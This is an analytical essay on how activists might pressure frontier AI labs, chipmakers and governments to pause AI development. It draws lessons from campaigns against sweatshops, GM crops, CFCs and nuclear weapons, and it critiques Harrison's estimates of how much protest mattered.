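Suppose the change is worth 10 to the activist, the reward costs 2 to provide and the harm costs 6 to inflict. If the firm gives in with probability p = 0.6, the activist's expected gain is 4.8 − 2.4 = 2.4. If p is 0.3, the activist expects to lose 1.8 (2.4 − 4.2), and should run a smaller campaign or pick another firm. The activist has to inflict the harm only when the threat fails, so threatening a firm that will probably give in has a low expected cost. In the model, firms that give in easily face bigger demands and heavier threats than stubborn ones.

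The same reasoning explains why activists so rarely demonstrate in favour of a company. With the cost curves in Baron and Diermeier's example, the ideal ratio of reward to harm is (1 − p)/p, multiplied by how hard harm is to deliver relative to reward. If p is 0.5 and rewards are three times as hard to deliver as harm, the activist should offer 1 unit of reward for every 3 of harm. If p is 0.75, the ratio is 1 to 9.

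A firm can also fight. Baron and Diermeier put the chance that the campaign succeeds at

(sympathy × harm) ÷ (sympathy × harm + fighting effort)

where sympathy stands for how much the public supports the cause. With harm of 5 and a fighting effort of 10, the campaign has an even chance if sympathy is 2 and a one-in-three chance if it is 1. Much depends on what the firm expects after a defeat. In the model it fights if it thinks the activists will use a victory to demand as much as they can, and a responsive firm may concede at once if it trusts them to keep to their original terms. AI campaigners have a problem here, because many of them say openly that they want frontier development to stop. A lab that agrees to something smaller, such as outside audits, can expect another demand fairly soon.

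A company that has conceded to a campaign has an interest in seeing it succeed against competitors. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) campaigned against banks that financed damaging projects in poor countries. Citigroup fought for three years before it gave in, Bank of America agreed at once, and JP Morgan Chase gave way after a year. Citigroup's concessions put it under constraints that its rivals didn't face, so its chief executive offered to call the other two banks and urge them to make similar changes, and RAN accepted.

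Firms that nobody has targeted yet may change too. In the invented example, a firm would spend up to 5, the harm it fears, to make a rival look like the better target. Two firms may therefore both improve even though the activist can afford only one campaign. But early concessions are pointless if another group targets the firm anyway. The threat of a campaign can also backfire, because a firm that would give in has a reason to look tough, for instance by fighting regulators and lawsuits harder than it otherwise would.

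The main obstacle to pressuring a frontier AI developer is how much it would lose by conceding. If a lab would lose 60% of its value by stopping alone, because customers, staff and investors would go elsewhere, no protest group could threaten enough harm to make it stop. If every rival stopped too, the loss might fall to 10%, which is the economic case for a conditional pause. Even that is probably more than a few hundred marchers can inflict. Baron and Diermeier note that campaigns can also do harm indirectly, by attracting politicians' attention and raising the risk of regulation. For a lab, this threat is probably larger than anything protesters can do to its sales.

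### Which firms activists choose

RAN wanted to target an American carmaker in its climate campaign and chose Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand, while General Motors had nine. Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, had supported environmental causes and so seemed likely to respond. Other groups were already attacking the company. It also had the lowest average fuel economy of the American carmakers, which was the only one of these reasons that concerned its conduct.

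The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child examined this pattern in the anti-sweatshop movement in "Shaming the Corporation". They searched trade journals for reports of activism against 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear firms between 1993 and 2000. According to Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014), firms were more likely to become targets if they were large, had prominent brands or had good corporate reputations, and firms with all three traits were "nearly guaranteed" to become targets. Firms that relied heavily on foreign factories were not necessarily more likely to be targets, although the movement was known for opposing globalisation.

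Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that naming and shaming depends on companies being "shamable". Activists most often targeted "branded marketers" such as Nike and Liz Claiborne, which design and advertise clothes but make few of them. Bartley suspected that these firms also put more pressure on their suppliers than others did, so activists may not have chosen them for their fame alone. Trade journals are also more likely to cover a protest against Nike than one against an obscure textile mill, so the data may overstate how much a brand matters. The study covers which firms activists targeted, not which firms changed. Bartley had found in earlier work that anti-sweatshop activism reduced the sales of specialised clothing and footwear brands, and that major protests temporarily lowered share prices.

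The French campaign chose its first three companies without particular justification, and one of them wasn't French. People wondered whether those three were worse than the rest, the companies complained, and the organisers privately admitted a mistake. The organisers later chose well-known firms and firms that had already made public commitments.

Campaigners' politics also affect which companies they target. Mena and Waeger (2014), in *Activism for Corporate Responsibility*, argue that where an industry has voluntary standards, radical groups tend to target firms in the stricter schemes, because they judge companies in absolute terms and want standards to keep rising. Moderate groups compare firms with one another, so they target those in weak schemes or in none. Mena and Waeger did not test this theory on data.

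On all these criteria, Anthropic is an obvious target. It is well known, it presents itself as the cautious developer, and its chief executive has said he would join a pause. xAI has a famous owner but less of a reputation for caution to lose. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are hard for Western campaigners to shame, and a street protest outside DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou is almost unthinkable.

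Pressing AI companies one at a time may have a serious flaw. If campaigns succeed first against the most responsive firms, the least responsive will be left in the race. That was tolerable in the clothing industry, because each firm that raised wages helped its own workers whatever its rivals did. A cautious lab that drops out helps much less if a reckless one takes its place, and on some views it makes things worse.

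### Industries have openings too

Political scientists describe governments as more or less open to protest, and Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, extended the idea to industries. She argued that the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops in Western Europe did so well largely because of the industry's structure, meaning its economic, organisational and cultural features. Who buys from whom is an economic feature, for example, while managers' beliefs about their customers are partly cultural.

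In the late 1990s, British activists effectively closed their country's market to GM foods, while a similar American movement had a negligible impact. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) attributes much of the difference to the companies between seed firms and shoppers, which in Britain included a few supermarket chains that guarded their reputations. Other differences between the countries may also have contributed, such as Britain's recent mad cow disease crisis, which had badly damaged trust in official assurances about food.

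The American group RAN could not easily hurt the logging company Boise Cascade, because ordinary people didn't buy from it, so RAN targeted the company's customers instead. Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, quickly pledged to stop buying products made from old-growth timber. Home Depot followed, and its main rival, Lowe's, agreed before RAN had run any of its prepared advertisements. Facing the loss of these buyers, Boise Cascade stopped logging old-growth forests. Animal rights campaigns succeeded against cosmetics firms but similar campaigns failed against drug companies, which fits the same pattern, since people can switch shampoos more easily than medicines.

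Whether campaigners gain from targeting companies depends partly on whether a government is ready to regulate. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which, when no regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists. When a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to head off a law, and private politics (activists and firms dealing with each other directly) then hurts activists and benefits firms. Egorov and Harstad think this fits the fact that there is more activism against companies in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. It would follow that AI campaigners have more to gain from pressing companies while Congress is doing nothing. If Congress came close to passing a strict law, voluntary promises from the labs might hurt campaigners by making the law less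 likely to pass.

### Firms that operate in many countries

A multinational company answers to several governments. Its home state, where it has its headquarters, has authority over its managers and exports. A host state, where it has offices, customers or data centres, can control what it does there. The home state of most frontier developers is the United States, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has some power over an important lab.

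States struggle to regulate conduct outside their own territory. After about four years, when the retailers had struck back and the campaign was deadlocked, some of the French campaigners wanted to turn to national or European legislation. But France cannot legislate for subcontractors in China, Bangladesh or Guatemala, whereas the retailers could put conditions into their contracts with those suppliers. In AI the position is nearly the reverse, because the US government could regulate every American lab, while none of those labs has any authority over its rivals.

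Host states can still get companies to change their products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with new privacy notices, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data. The dispute did not concern the size of OpenAI's next model.

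A large market's rules sometimes spread to the rest of the world, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. If a firm can't afford to leave the European Union and finds it too expensive to make a separate version for Europe, it applies the European rule everywhere. AI models seem well suited to this because a company trains a model once and sells it in many places, so a European rule about training or testing would affect the model wherever it is sold. But a company can hold a model back from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that handle images. The rule also applies only when a company wants to sell in Europe, so it wouldn't cover models that a lab uses internally and never sells, which also worry campaigners who fear loss of control.

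Companies often answer proposed rules by threatening to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. When California debated a safety bill in 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer had its headquarters. A company cannot escape a law written that way just by moving its headquarters.

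Campaigners call the problem behind these threats leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to firms or countries that the restriction does not cover. If a country's rule removes 60 units of activity at home and 30 units reappear elsewhere, leakage is 50 percent. Reliable estimates of the leakage caused by protest campaigns are rare. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of how the German movement against biotechnology affected the country's drug companies, found that investments in some firms "were tilted away from domestic biotechnology projects". The movement made investment seem more uncertain, but firms reacted differently depending on how they made decisions. Leakage did happen, but it was uneven, and a company that threatens to move may not do so.

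Leakage can be large even if very little AI development physically moves. Moving a lab is hard, because its senior researchers mostly live around San Francisco, its data centres need power contracts that take years to arrange, and an American company could hardly relocate to China. But if one lab stops, its customers and investors can switch to a rival within weeks, and its engineers can do so almost as fast. A city that bans AI training mostly faces leakage between places, while a campaign against a single company faces leakage between firms, which I expect to be worse. A national law prevents leakage between firms within the country, but not leakage to other countries.

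### A few developers

About five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) are at or near the frontier, along with roughly as many Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The exact count depends on how close to the best models a company must come, but nearly all of them fall under the authority of either the American or the Chinese government. This gives campaigns reason to press individual companies, since each accounts for a sizeable share of the risky activity, and the American and Chinese presidents, who together have authority over almost all of it.

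Firms can agree on a pause more easily when there are few of them, because a handful of chief executives can know and watch one another. They can also resist a campaign more easily. When French retailers faced the sweatshop campaign, they cooperated on a joint counterstrategy, and the campaign reached deadlock. American forestry firms already had a trade association when activists targeted them, and over 90 percent of its members joined its own forestry standards scheme. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up a similar body for AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023.

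Voluntary schemes of this kind can disappoint the people who asked for them. Mena and Waeger describe how Friends of the Earth pressed the British supermarket Tesco and other firms in 2005 to join a scheme for sustainable palm oil. Most joined, but four years later the group withdrew its support and called the scheme a "smokescreen".

Antitrust law is another obstacle. In the United States, competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking it. A safety agreement might survive in court, but company lawyers would not want to test this. The legal risk gives the labs a respectable reason to ask Washington to act first, and gives campaigners a reason to ask the government for an exemption even if their main demand is on the companies.

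Competition among the labs also affects boycotts. USApp's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018) summarises Egorov and Harstad's model for general readers. A firm suffers more from angry customers when they can easily go to a competitor, and a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude or Gemini in a few minutes. A boycott could therefore work well if the complaint is about something that one company does and another doesn't, such as how it treats users' data. If the complaint is that all the labs are racing, a boycott only moves subscription money to another lab that is also racing.

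### Many users and free models

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and thousands of businesses build their own products on the leading models. No campaign can pressure all these users one by one. It has to find an intermediary between them and the developers, as supermarkets were for GM food, or ask a legislature for a rule that covers everyone.

Business customers are the nearest equivalent to Home Depot. A bank or a hospital group that buys AI services has a reputation to protect and could demand safety audits from its supplier. Public bodies are customers too. The French campaigners persuaded municipalities to set social standards for the uniforms and school equipment they bought, and some small makers of workwear adopted ethical criteria partly as a result. But the municipalities bought few clothes, and none from the big retailers that the campaign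 most wanted to change. An AI campaign would probably meet the same difficulty, because a city that refuses to buy a chatbot for its call centre accounts for a tiny share of any lab's revenue.

Free models are harder still for campaigns to target. Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A campaign therefore has to press the developer before release. Afterwards it can turn to hosting sites such as Hugging Face or to governments, but neither can reach copies that people have already downloaded.

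Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In late 2025 it put the gap at about three months on average. The two estimates used different measures, so the gap may not have closed as much as they suggest, and developers can tune a model to score well on well-known tests. Still, if the gap is a matter of months, open models would soon match the closed labs' current abilities even if a campaign stopped only those labs.

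### The chip supply chain

AI developers depend on a few suppliers for the chips they use to train models. Nvidia designs virtually all of these chips, according to PauseAI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. PauseAI treats a halt at either company, or at ASML, as an alternative to a treaty, and it wants campaigners to press the companies or the governments with power over them.

| Stage | Who controls it | Governments with power over it | How soon a halt would affect training |
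|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia leads; Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own | United States, China | Months, as existing chips keep running |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC leads by a wide margin; Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC follow | Taiwan, United States, China | Months |
| Lithography machines | ASML alone makes the most advanced kind | Netherlands, United States | Years, as chipmakers already own machines |
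| Data centres | Cloud companies and the labs themselves | National, state and local governments | At once, but only at that site |

PauseAI's argument is weakest for chip design. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon, so a halt at Nvidia would hurt some labs far more than others. The argument is stronger for fabrication, because TSMC makes those chips as well as Nvidia's. Lithography is the narrowest chokepoint, but stopping ASML's deliveries of new machines would take the longest to have an effect, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has. Those machines need ASML's parts and engineers, so a refusal to service them would affect production much sooner.

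ASML is also a poor target by Baron and Diermeier's reasoning. It sells to a handful of chipmakers and nothing to the public, so a boycott is impossible, and conceding would cost it a large part of its business. It doesn't supply the AI labs directly, so to cut them off it would have to stop selling machines to TSMC, which also uses them to make phone and car chips, or persuade TSMC to turn the labs away. In the formula used earlier to compare targets, ASML might cover 90 percent of the activity, with a 50 percent chance that its decision would hold. Its chance of agreeing would then have to be 2.7 percent to match the single AI company's value of 0.012, and campaigners might put its real chance well below that.

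Governments have shown that using this chokepoint works, at least for a time. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and Chinese chipmakers fell behind. But in 2023 SMIC made a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei with older machines, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Restricting access gives others a reason to develop alternatives. This record is a good reason to press the Dutch and American governments, which already control these exports, as the December 2025 protesters in Amsterdam partly did. It is also a reason to expect any gains to fade.

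Data centres are hard to hide, and they need land, water, electricity and usually a permit. They are therefore the one part of the AI supply chain where an ordinary local council has a say, which helps explain why local disputes over them are common. But no single site is essential, and a developer that loses a permit in one county can apply in the next.

### Why training and use pull campaigns apart

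Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more and requires very large numbers of chips working together. A company pays that cost before it has any customers, so only a few can afford to try. Once the model exists, copying it costs almost nothing and running it for one user is cheap, so those few companies' products reach hundreds of millions of people.

Campaigners who fear extinction focus on the first stage. They need a handful of decisions, so they lobby chief executives, presidents and chip suppliers, and have little reason to lobby employers or schools. People who worry about jobs, fraud or biased hiring software focus on the second stage. They need rules for many thousands of organisations, which only a legislature or a regulator can realistically impose. Halting the development of more advanced models would not help them much, because the models already on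 sale would go on displacing workers. The two groups can march together in San Francisco, but they have good reasons to lobby different institutions.

The division is not permanent. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 80,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years, and far more organisations can afford 10,000. A campaign that wants to stop AI from reaching a particular level of capability by pressing a few developers therefore has limited time. After that, it would face many developers, and its options would be more like those of the people who worry about jobs.

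## Technology campaigns that worked through national governments

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe had to deal with a handful of seed companies and millions of farmers and shoppers. Between 1996 and 1999 they helped turn much of the European Union (EU) against GM crops, and the EU then approved no new ones for almost five years. Although approval was partly up to the EU, the campaigners mostly pressed national governments and supermarkets. Campaigns against ozone-depleting gases and the nuclear arms race also pressed national governments, and treaties followed in both cases.

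### From mad cows to national bans

Seed companies make GM crops by inserting genes that let the plants survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. Until 1996 few Europeans took much notice of these crops, and France was the industry's favourite country. By then France had hosted 386 field trials, more than 30 percent of the EU total, according to *Swings and roundabouts* (Marris 2000), a history of French policy on the crops.

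A run of bad news followed, most of it not about crops. In March 1996 the British government said that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably passed to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn the first shiploads of American GM soya and maize reached European ports without labels. Greenpeace launched a Europe-wide campaign and warned that the imports would end up in 60 percent of processed foods, where shoppers could not avoid them. The French newspaper Libération ran the headline "Beware of mad soya!" In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and the news damaged the reputation of genetic engineering in general.

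People in focus groups compared GM crops to BSE because both seemed to show that officials can't foresee all the harm, put money first and act late. Scientists complained that BSE had nothing to do with GM crops, but Marris thought they misunderstood the comparison, which was about how officials treat risk. AI campaigns might likewise gain support from an accident that has little to do with superintelligence, if it makes people distrust the same companies and regulators.

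The first big dispute was over Bt176, a maize that makes its own insecticide. Its maker, which soon became part of Novartis, applied through France to sell it across the EU. In June 1996 thirteen of the fifteen member governments opposed the application, one abstained and only France supported it. But the rules let the European Commission, the EU's executive, approve a product unless the governments rejected it unanimously. The Commission approved Bt176 in December, while ships full of American maize were waiting to unload.

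Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned a genetically modified maize in February and March 1997 under a safeguard clause in an EU directive. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, traces the Austrian controversy over genetic engineering to a botched field trial in 1996. About 1.2 million Austrians signed a national petition against the technology in April 1997.

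France reversed its policy on genetically modified maize several times. The agriculture minister authorised Bt176 maize on 4 February 1997. Eight days later the prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let French farmers grow it, after his environment minister, Corinne Lepage, had written to him about the risks. People in France could therefore import and eat the maize but not plant it. The next government allowed planting, and France's highest administrative court then suspended the permission. Marris argues that these reversals did much to start and prolong the controversy. If so, campaigners deserve a little less credit than they usually get, because the state's own decisions gave them much of their best material.

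### Supermarkets and the halt on approvals

British supermarkets acted on genetically modified (GM) food before the government did. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in early 1998. The following February, a group of scientists publicly backed Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had lost his job after claiming on television that GM food could damage health. (The Royal Society later judged his experiments flawed.) GM food led the British news for more than a week, and the major supermarkets promised to drop GM ingredients from their own brands. In March, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer formed an association with French, Irish, Swiss, Belgian and Italian chains to find GM-free supplies. Just Food reported that Europe's first GM food, a tomato paste launched in 1996, disappeared from the shelves in 1999.

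Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, thought the British supermarkets that followed Iceland in withdrawing GM food did so more to protect their competitive position than out of concern about safety. People in his focus groups nevertheless took the withdrawals as proof that GM food was dangerous. A campaign against shops therefore also affected the public opinion that governments had to deal with.

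Most of the supermarkets acted a year or two after the first national bans, so they can't have caused those bans. Austria is a partial exception, because two chains there, Spar and Julius Meinl, declared their ranges GM-free in late 1996, shortly before the Austrian ban.

In 1998 France and Greece banned GM varieties of oilseed rape. On 25 June 1999 France, Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block all new approvals until the EU tightened its rules. Three years earlier, France had been the only government to support Bt176. The five countries held 30 of the 87 weighted votes at the time, and 26 were enough to deny a product the majority it needed. The Commission could still legally approve products over the governments' objections, as it had with Bt176, but it did not do so again until May 2004.

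By then many food companies preferred common EU rules to a patchwork of national ones. Suppose a manufacturer sells in five countries and spends 3 to comply with each country's rule, or 15 in total. If one strict European rule would cost it 8, it will lobby for that rule, although it would prefer no rule at all. Supermarkets' labelling standards also differed from country to country. Seifert reports that the Commission standardised labelling because these differences threatened the single market.

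Many of the campaigners had asked for a permanent ban, but the laws the EU finished in 2003 required labelling and a record of each GM ingredient's path through the food chain, so that approvals could resume. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in a preliminary ruling in February 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. National governments resisted for longer than the Commission, and in July 2005 they refused to let it take legal action against Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg over their remaining bans.

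### Checking the numbers

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Charlie Harrison, 2023) looks at several cases in which protest may have held back a technology. Harrison's longer study of the GM case gives figures for public opinion, field trials and planted land. Most of these figures are accurate, but some need correction.

He reports that opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Gaskell's table has the same 1999 figures for France and Greece but 53 percent for Britain. These percentages cover only the "decided public", whose answers about usefulness, risk and morality formed one of three common patterns, so they leave out many people.

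| Share of the EU public, GM food | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents, among the decided only | 39% | 53% |
| Opponents, among everyone interviewed | 20% | 24% |
| Supporters, including those who saw some risk, among everyone interviewed | 32% | 21% |

Among everyone interviewed, support fell by 11 points and opposition rose by only 4. The campaign, or the news that helped it, seems to have made more people doubtful than hostile. That was enough for the campaign to succeed, because governments and shops had little reason to defend a product that hardly anyone wanted. Opinion also varied greatly between countries. Among people who had made up their minds in 1999, only 25 percent in the Netherlands and 30 percent in Spain opposed GM food. Some opinions rested on confusion. Just Food cited a survey in which 35 percent of Europeans believed that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes, and another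 30 percent did not know.

According to Harrison, the number of new field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. He attributes part of the decline to activists who destroyed test crops, because growers then had to pay for guards and fences. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 for security. The halt on approvals is probably the larger cause, since few companies will pay to test a crop they can't sell.

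Harrison slightly understates Europe's planted area when he says that it grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year by 2018, against more than 70 million in the United States. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the crops, counted about 0.12 million hectares in the EU that year, nearly all of it in Spain, and 75 million in the United States. The gap is very large on either count. Harrison also dates the halt from 1999 to 2002, but Seifert's end date of May 2004 is better, because that month the Commission approved its first new GM product, a maize from the Swiss firm Syngenta.

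The campaign against GM foods is useful to AI campaigners as evidence of what protest can achieve, but its success does not mean it was right about the science. Scientific bodies have generally found that approved GM foods are as safe as conventional ones, and Harrison accepts that Europe regulated them too strictly.

### Why many points of decision helped

Bt176 maize had to get past a French advisory committee, the European Commission, a vote of the other governments and a French minister. French farmers could then plant it only if the agriculture ministry entered each variety in a national seed register. Any other country could invoke the safeguard clause, a court could suspend a permission, and shops could refuse to stock the product. Opponents lost at several of these points but kept the maize out of most European fields.

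If a product needs six separate decisions in its favour and has an 80 percent chance of winning each, its chance of winning all six is only about 26 percent (0.8 to the power of 6), assuming the decisions are independent. Real decisions influence one another. For example, a minister who has just watched Austria ban a crop will be more nervous about approving it. If the six decisions tend to go the same way, the chance of winning them all is higher than 26 percent, but it can't exceed 80 percent.

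Campaigners could also begin wherever they had the best chance. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had offices or member groups in many countries, and unlabelled American soya reached all of them at about the same time. According to Seifert, these groups lobbied mainly national governments and staged events for the national press, although they also had people in Brussels. Governments then took the pressure to the EU level. The European Parliament also sided with the campaigners but had less effect than the governments. The resulting remedy covered the whole EU.

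Allies in office also helped campaigners. Green parties joined the governing coalitions in France in 1997 and Germany in 1998. Decentralisation did little for campaigners where the government was unsympathetic. Spain's government ignored its critics, and from 1998 Spain was the only EU country to grow GM crops on a large scale.

From 1999, international groups tried to repeat their European success in the United States, where federal agencies had already approved the main crops and farmers were planting them widely. They could point to scandals there too, such as the discovery in food of a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals, but they never had a comparable effect. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) explains the difference between European and American rules by collective action, meaning how well the interests on each side could organise. Schurman's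 account of the industry's structure, with its few reputation-conscious supermarkets, is compatible with this. Both explanations suggest that campaigners could not repeat the European result everywhere just by working harder.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the propellant in many spray cans and the coolant in most refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. American environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, publicised the hypothesis and asked regulators for a ban. Many shoppers had stopped buying spray cans by the time the federal government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Richard Benedick, who later led the American treaty negotiators, wrote that the US market for spray cans had already shrunk by nearly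 two thirds by then. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

These national bans applied to products whose manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps at little cost. CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever people release them, so national action had the same weakness that AI campaigners see in a ban by one country.

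The bans changed what governments wanted from one another. Countries that had banned CFC sprays asked for a worldwide ban, which would have cost their own companies nothing more. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which suited its companies because they had spare capacity. The talks were slow until 1985, when British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC use, and in 1990 they strengthened it into a full phase-out.

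By 1986, American companies had accepted the need for international limits on CFCs. They already faced restrictions at home and preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors, much as European food firms later preferred EU rules to national ones. DuPont, the largest producer, also expected to sell the substitutes. The US government expected the country to gain even if it acted alone. Official estimates summarised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein put the benefits to Americans at about $1.4 trillion if only the United States cut CFCs and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in, against costs of $21 billion.

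Protest probably mattered most early on. Friends of the Earth ran a boycott of CFC aerosols in Britain in the late 1980s, and British aerosol makers dropped their opposition to regulation, which may have helped with the 1990 revision of the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone hole, the availability of substitutes and the work of government scientists had already done much to bring about limits on CFCs.

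### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze lobbied its own government, though the freeze it wanted also covered the Soviet Union. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the campaign's founding appeal, which asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Americans could not lobby Moscow, so the campaign worked through town meetings, state ballots and Congress. By some estimates a million people marched in New York in June 1982. Voters in nine states approved freeze resolutions, and the House of Representatives passed one in May 1983. The Senate rejected it that autumn, and in 1984 Ronald Reagan was re-elected in a landslide over a Democrat who supported the freeze.

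The nuclear freeze campaign never got the freeze it asked for, but it may have influenced Reagan. At first he suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but he later told the protesters, "I'm with you." In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which scrapped all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and in 1991 the two countries signed START, which cut long-range weapons.

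European peace groups instead pressed their own governments to refuse the 572 American missiles that NATO had decided in 1979 to station in Western Europe. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London and The Hague in October 1983. The first missiles arrived in Britain and West Germany the following month. The Dutch government put off its decision for so long that no missiles had arrived in the Netherlands when the INF Treaty was signed.

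Historians disagree about what this protest achieved. Some think it pushed Reagan in 1981 to propose that both sides give up these missiles, an offer that became the basis of the 1987 treaty. Others think the Soviets agreed only because the missiles arrived despite the protests. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 matters on either view. The marchers had asked their own governments for national decisions, but they got what they wanted when two foreign leaders agreed to remove the missiles from the whole continent. The much later treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright came about through the United Nations, without any of the nuclear powers.

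### Harrison's estimates

Harrison tried to estimate how much protest mattered in each of these cases. His figure is the chance of the outcome with the protests minus its chance without them, in percentage points. For example, if the halt on GM approvals had a 90 percent chance with protests and a 50 percent chance without them, protest added 40 points.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
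|---|---|
| European halt on GM approvals, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international CFC rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| German exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |
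| More ambitious British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |

These numbers are Harrison's judgments. He spent two to five hours on most of the cases and wrote down a range for each. The GM estimate is much better supported, because he spent 70 to 80 hours on that history and surveyed six expert historians. But no one can observe what would have happened in the 1990s without Greenpeace, and Harrison did not use a statistical model to estimate it. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

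The first version of Harrison's formula overstated the effect of protests. It subtracted the chance of success without protests from 100 percent, as if protests had made success certain. If protests raised the chance of success from 50 to 70 percent, they added 20 percentage points, but the formula gave 50. A reader pointed this out, and Harrison corrected the definition.

Harrison chose cases in which something protesters had asked for did hold the technology back, so they are weak evidence of how often protest fails. An AI campaigner would be seriously mistaken to treat 30 to 50 points as the normal effect of protest, because the average over all technology campaigns, including forgotten ones, must be far lower.

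His estimates are lower for treaties than for the national decisions that came before them. The gap is partly built into the calculation, because every extra step between a protest and an outcome makes the effect smaller. For example, if protest raised the chance of Reagan's shift by 30 percentage points, and the shift raised the chance of a treaty by 33 points, then protest raised the chance of a treaty by about 10 points. Still, campaigners who press a national leader for a global rule should expect a similar drop.

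### Whether the GM route would work for AI

In his GM study, Harrison asked whether protests could lead the United States to impose a unilateral pause on AI development within about five years. He thought it possible but unlikely in the near term, mainly because no party in power supported a pause. He also gave three reasons why the European experience may not carry over.

The first difference is geopolitical rivalry. European governments did not think that refusing GM maize would make them lose a war or an arms race, whereas American politicians often describe AI as a race with China. Harrison thought the United States could still pause alone for a while because it controls so much of the supply of advanced chips. His other cases also partly answer the worry, since Sweden and Kazakhstan gave up nuclear weapons despite their obvious military value. But Sweden doubted that a small arsenal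 would make it safer, Kazakhstan got American money and technical help, and neither was in a close race with a rival that refused to stop. The nuclear freeze is the nearest parallel to AI, and it required the United States and the Soviet Union to act together.

European countries could each restrict GM crops, and the strictest ones led the others to tighten their rules. Harrison did not expect this among American states, because he thought companies would leave the strict ones. If California restricted the training of large models, he argued, companies could move their headquarters to Texas, as Oracle and Tesla had done. He thought that having many separate authorities in the United States might even favour industry. He cited a study of lobbying in which American corporations got their way 89 percent of the time and citizens' groups 40 percent, while in Europe both succeeded about 60 percent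 of the time.

Rules in a large market can change what companies do elsewhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. European resistance to GM crops affected farmers outside Europe. American maize exports to the EU collapsed, and in 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat after foreign buyers warned that they would not take it. California's car emission standards spread because carmakers wanted to sell there and other states adopted the same standards. California can also apply its rules to any company that sells there, including one that has moved to Texas. New York has passed an AI law similar to California's.

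This reply is sound but limited. Monsanto gave up its GM wheat because American wheat growers depend heavily on exports, but American farmers kept planting GM maize and soya, which had plenty of other buyers. A sales rule also would not apply to an AI model that a lab never sells.

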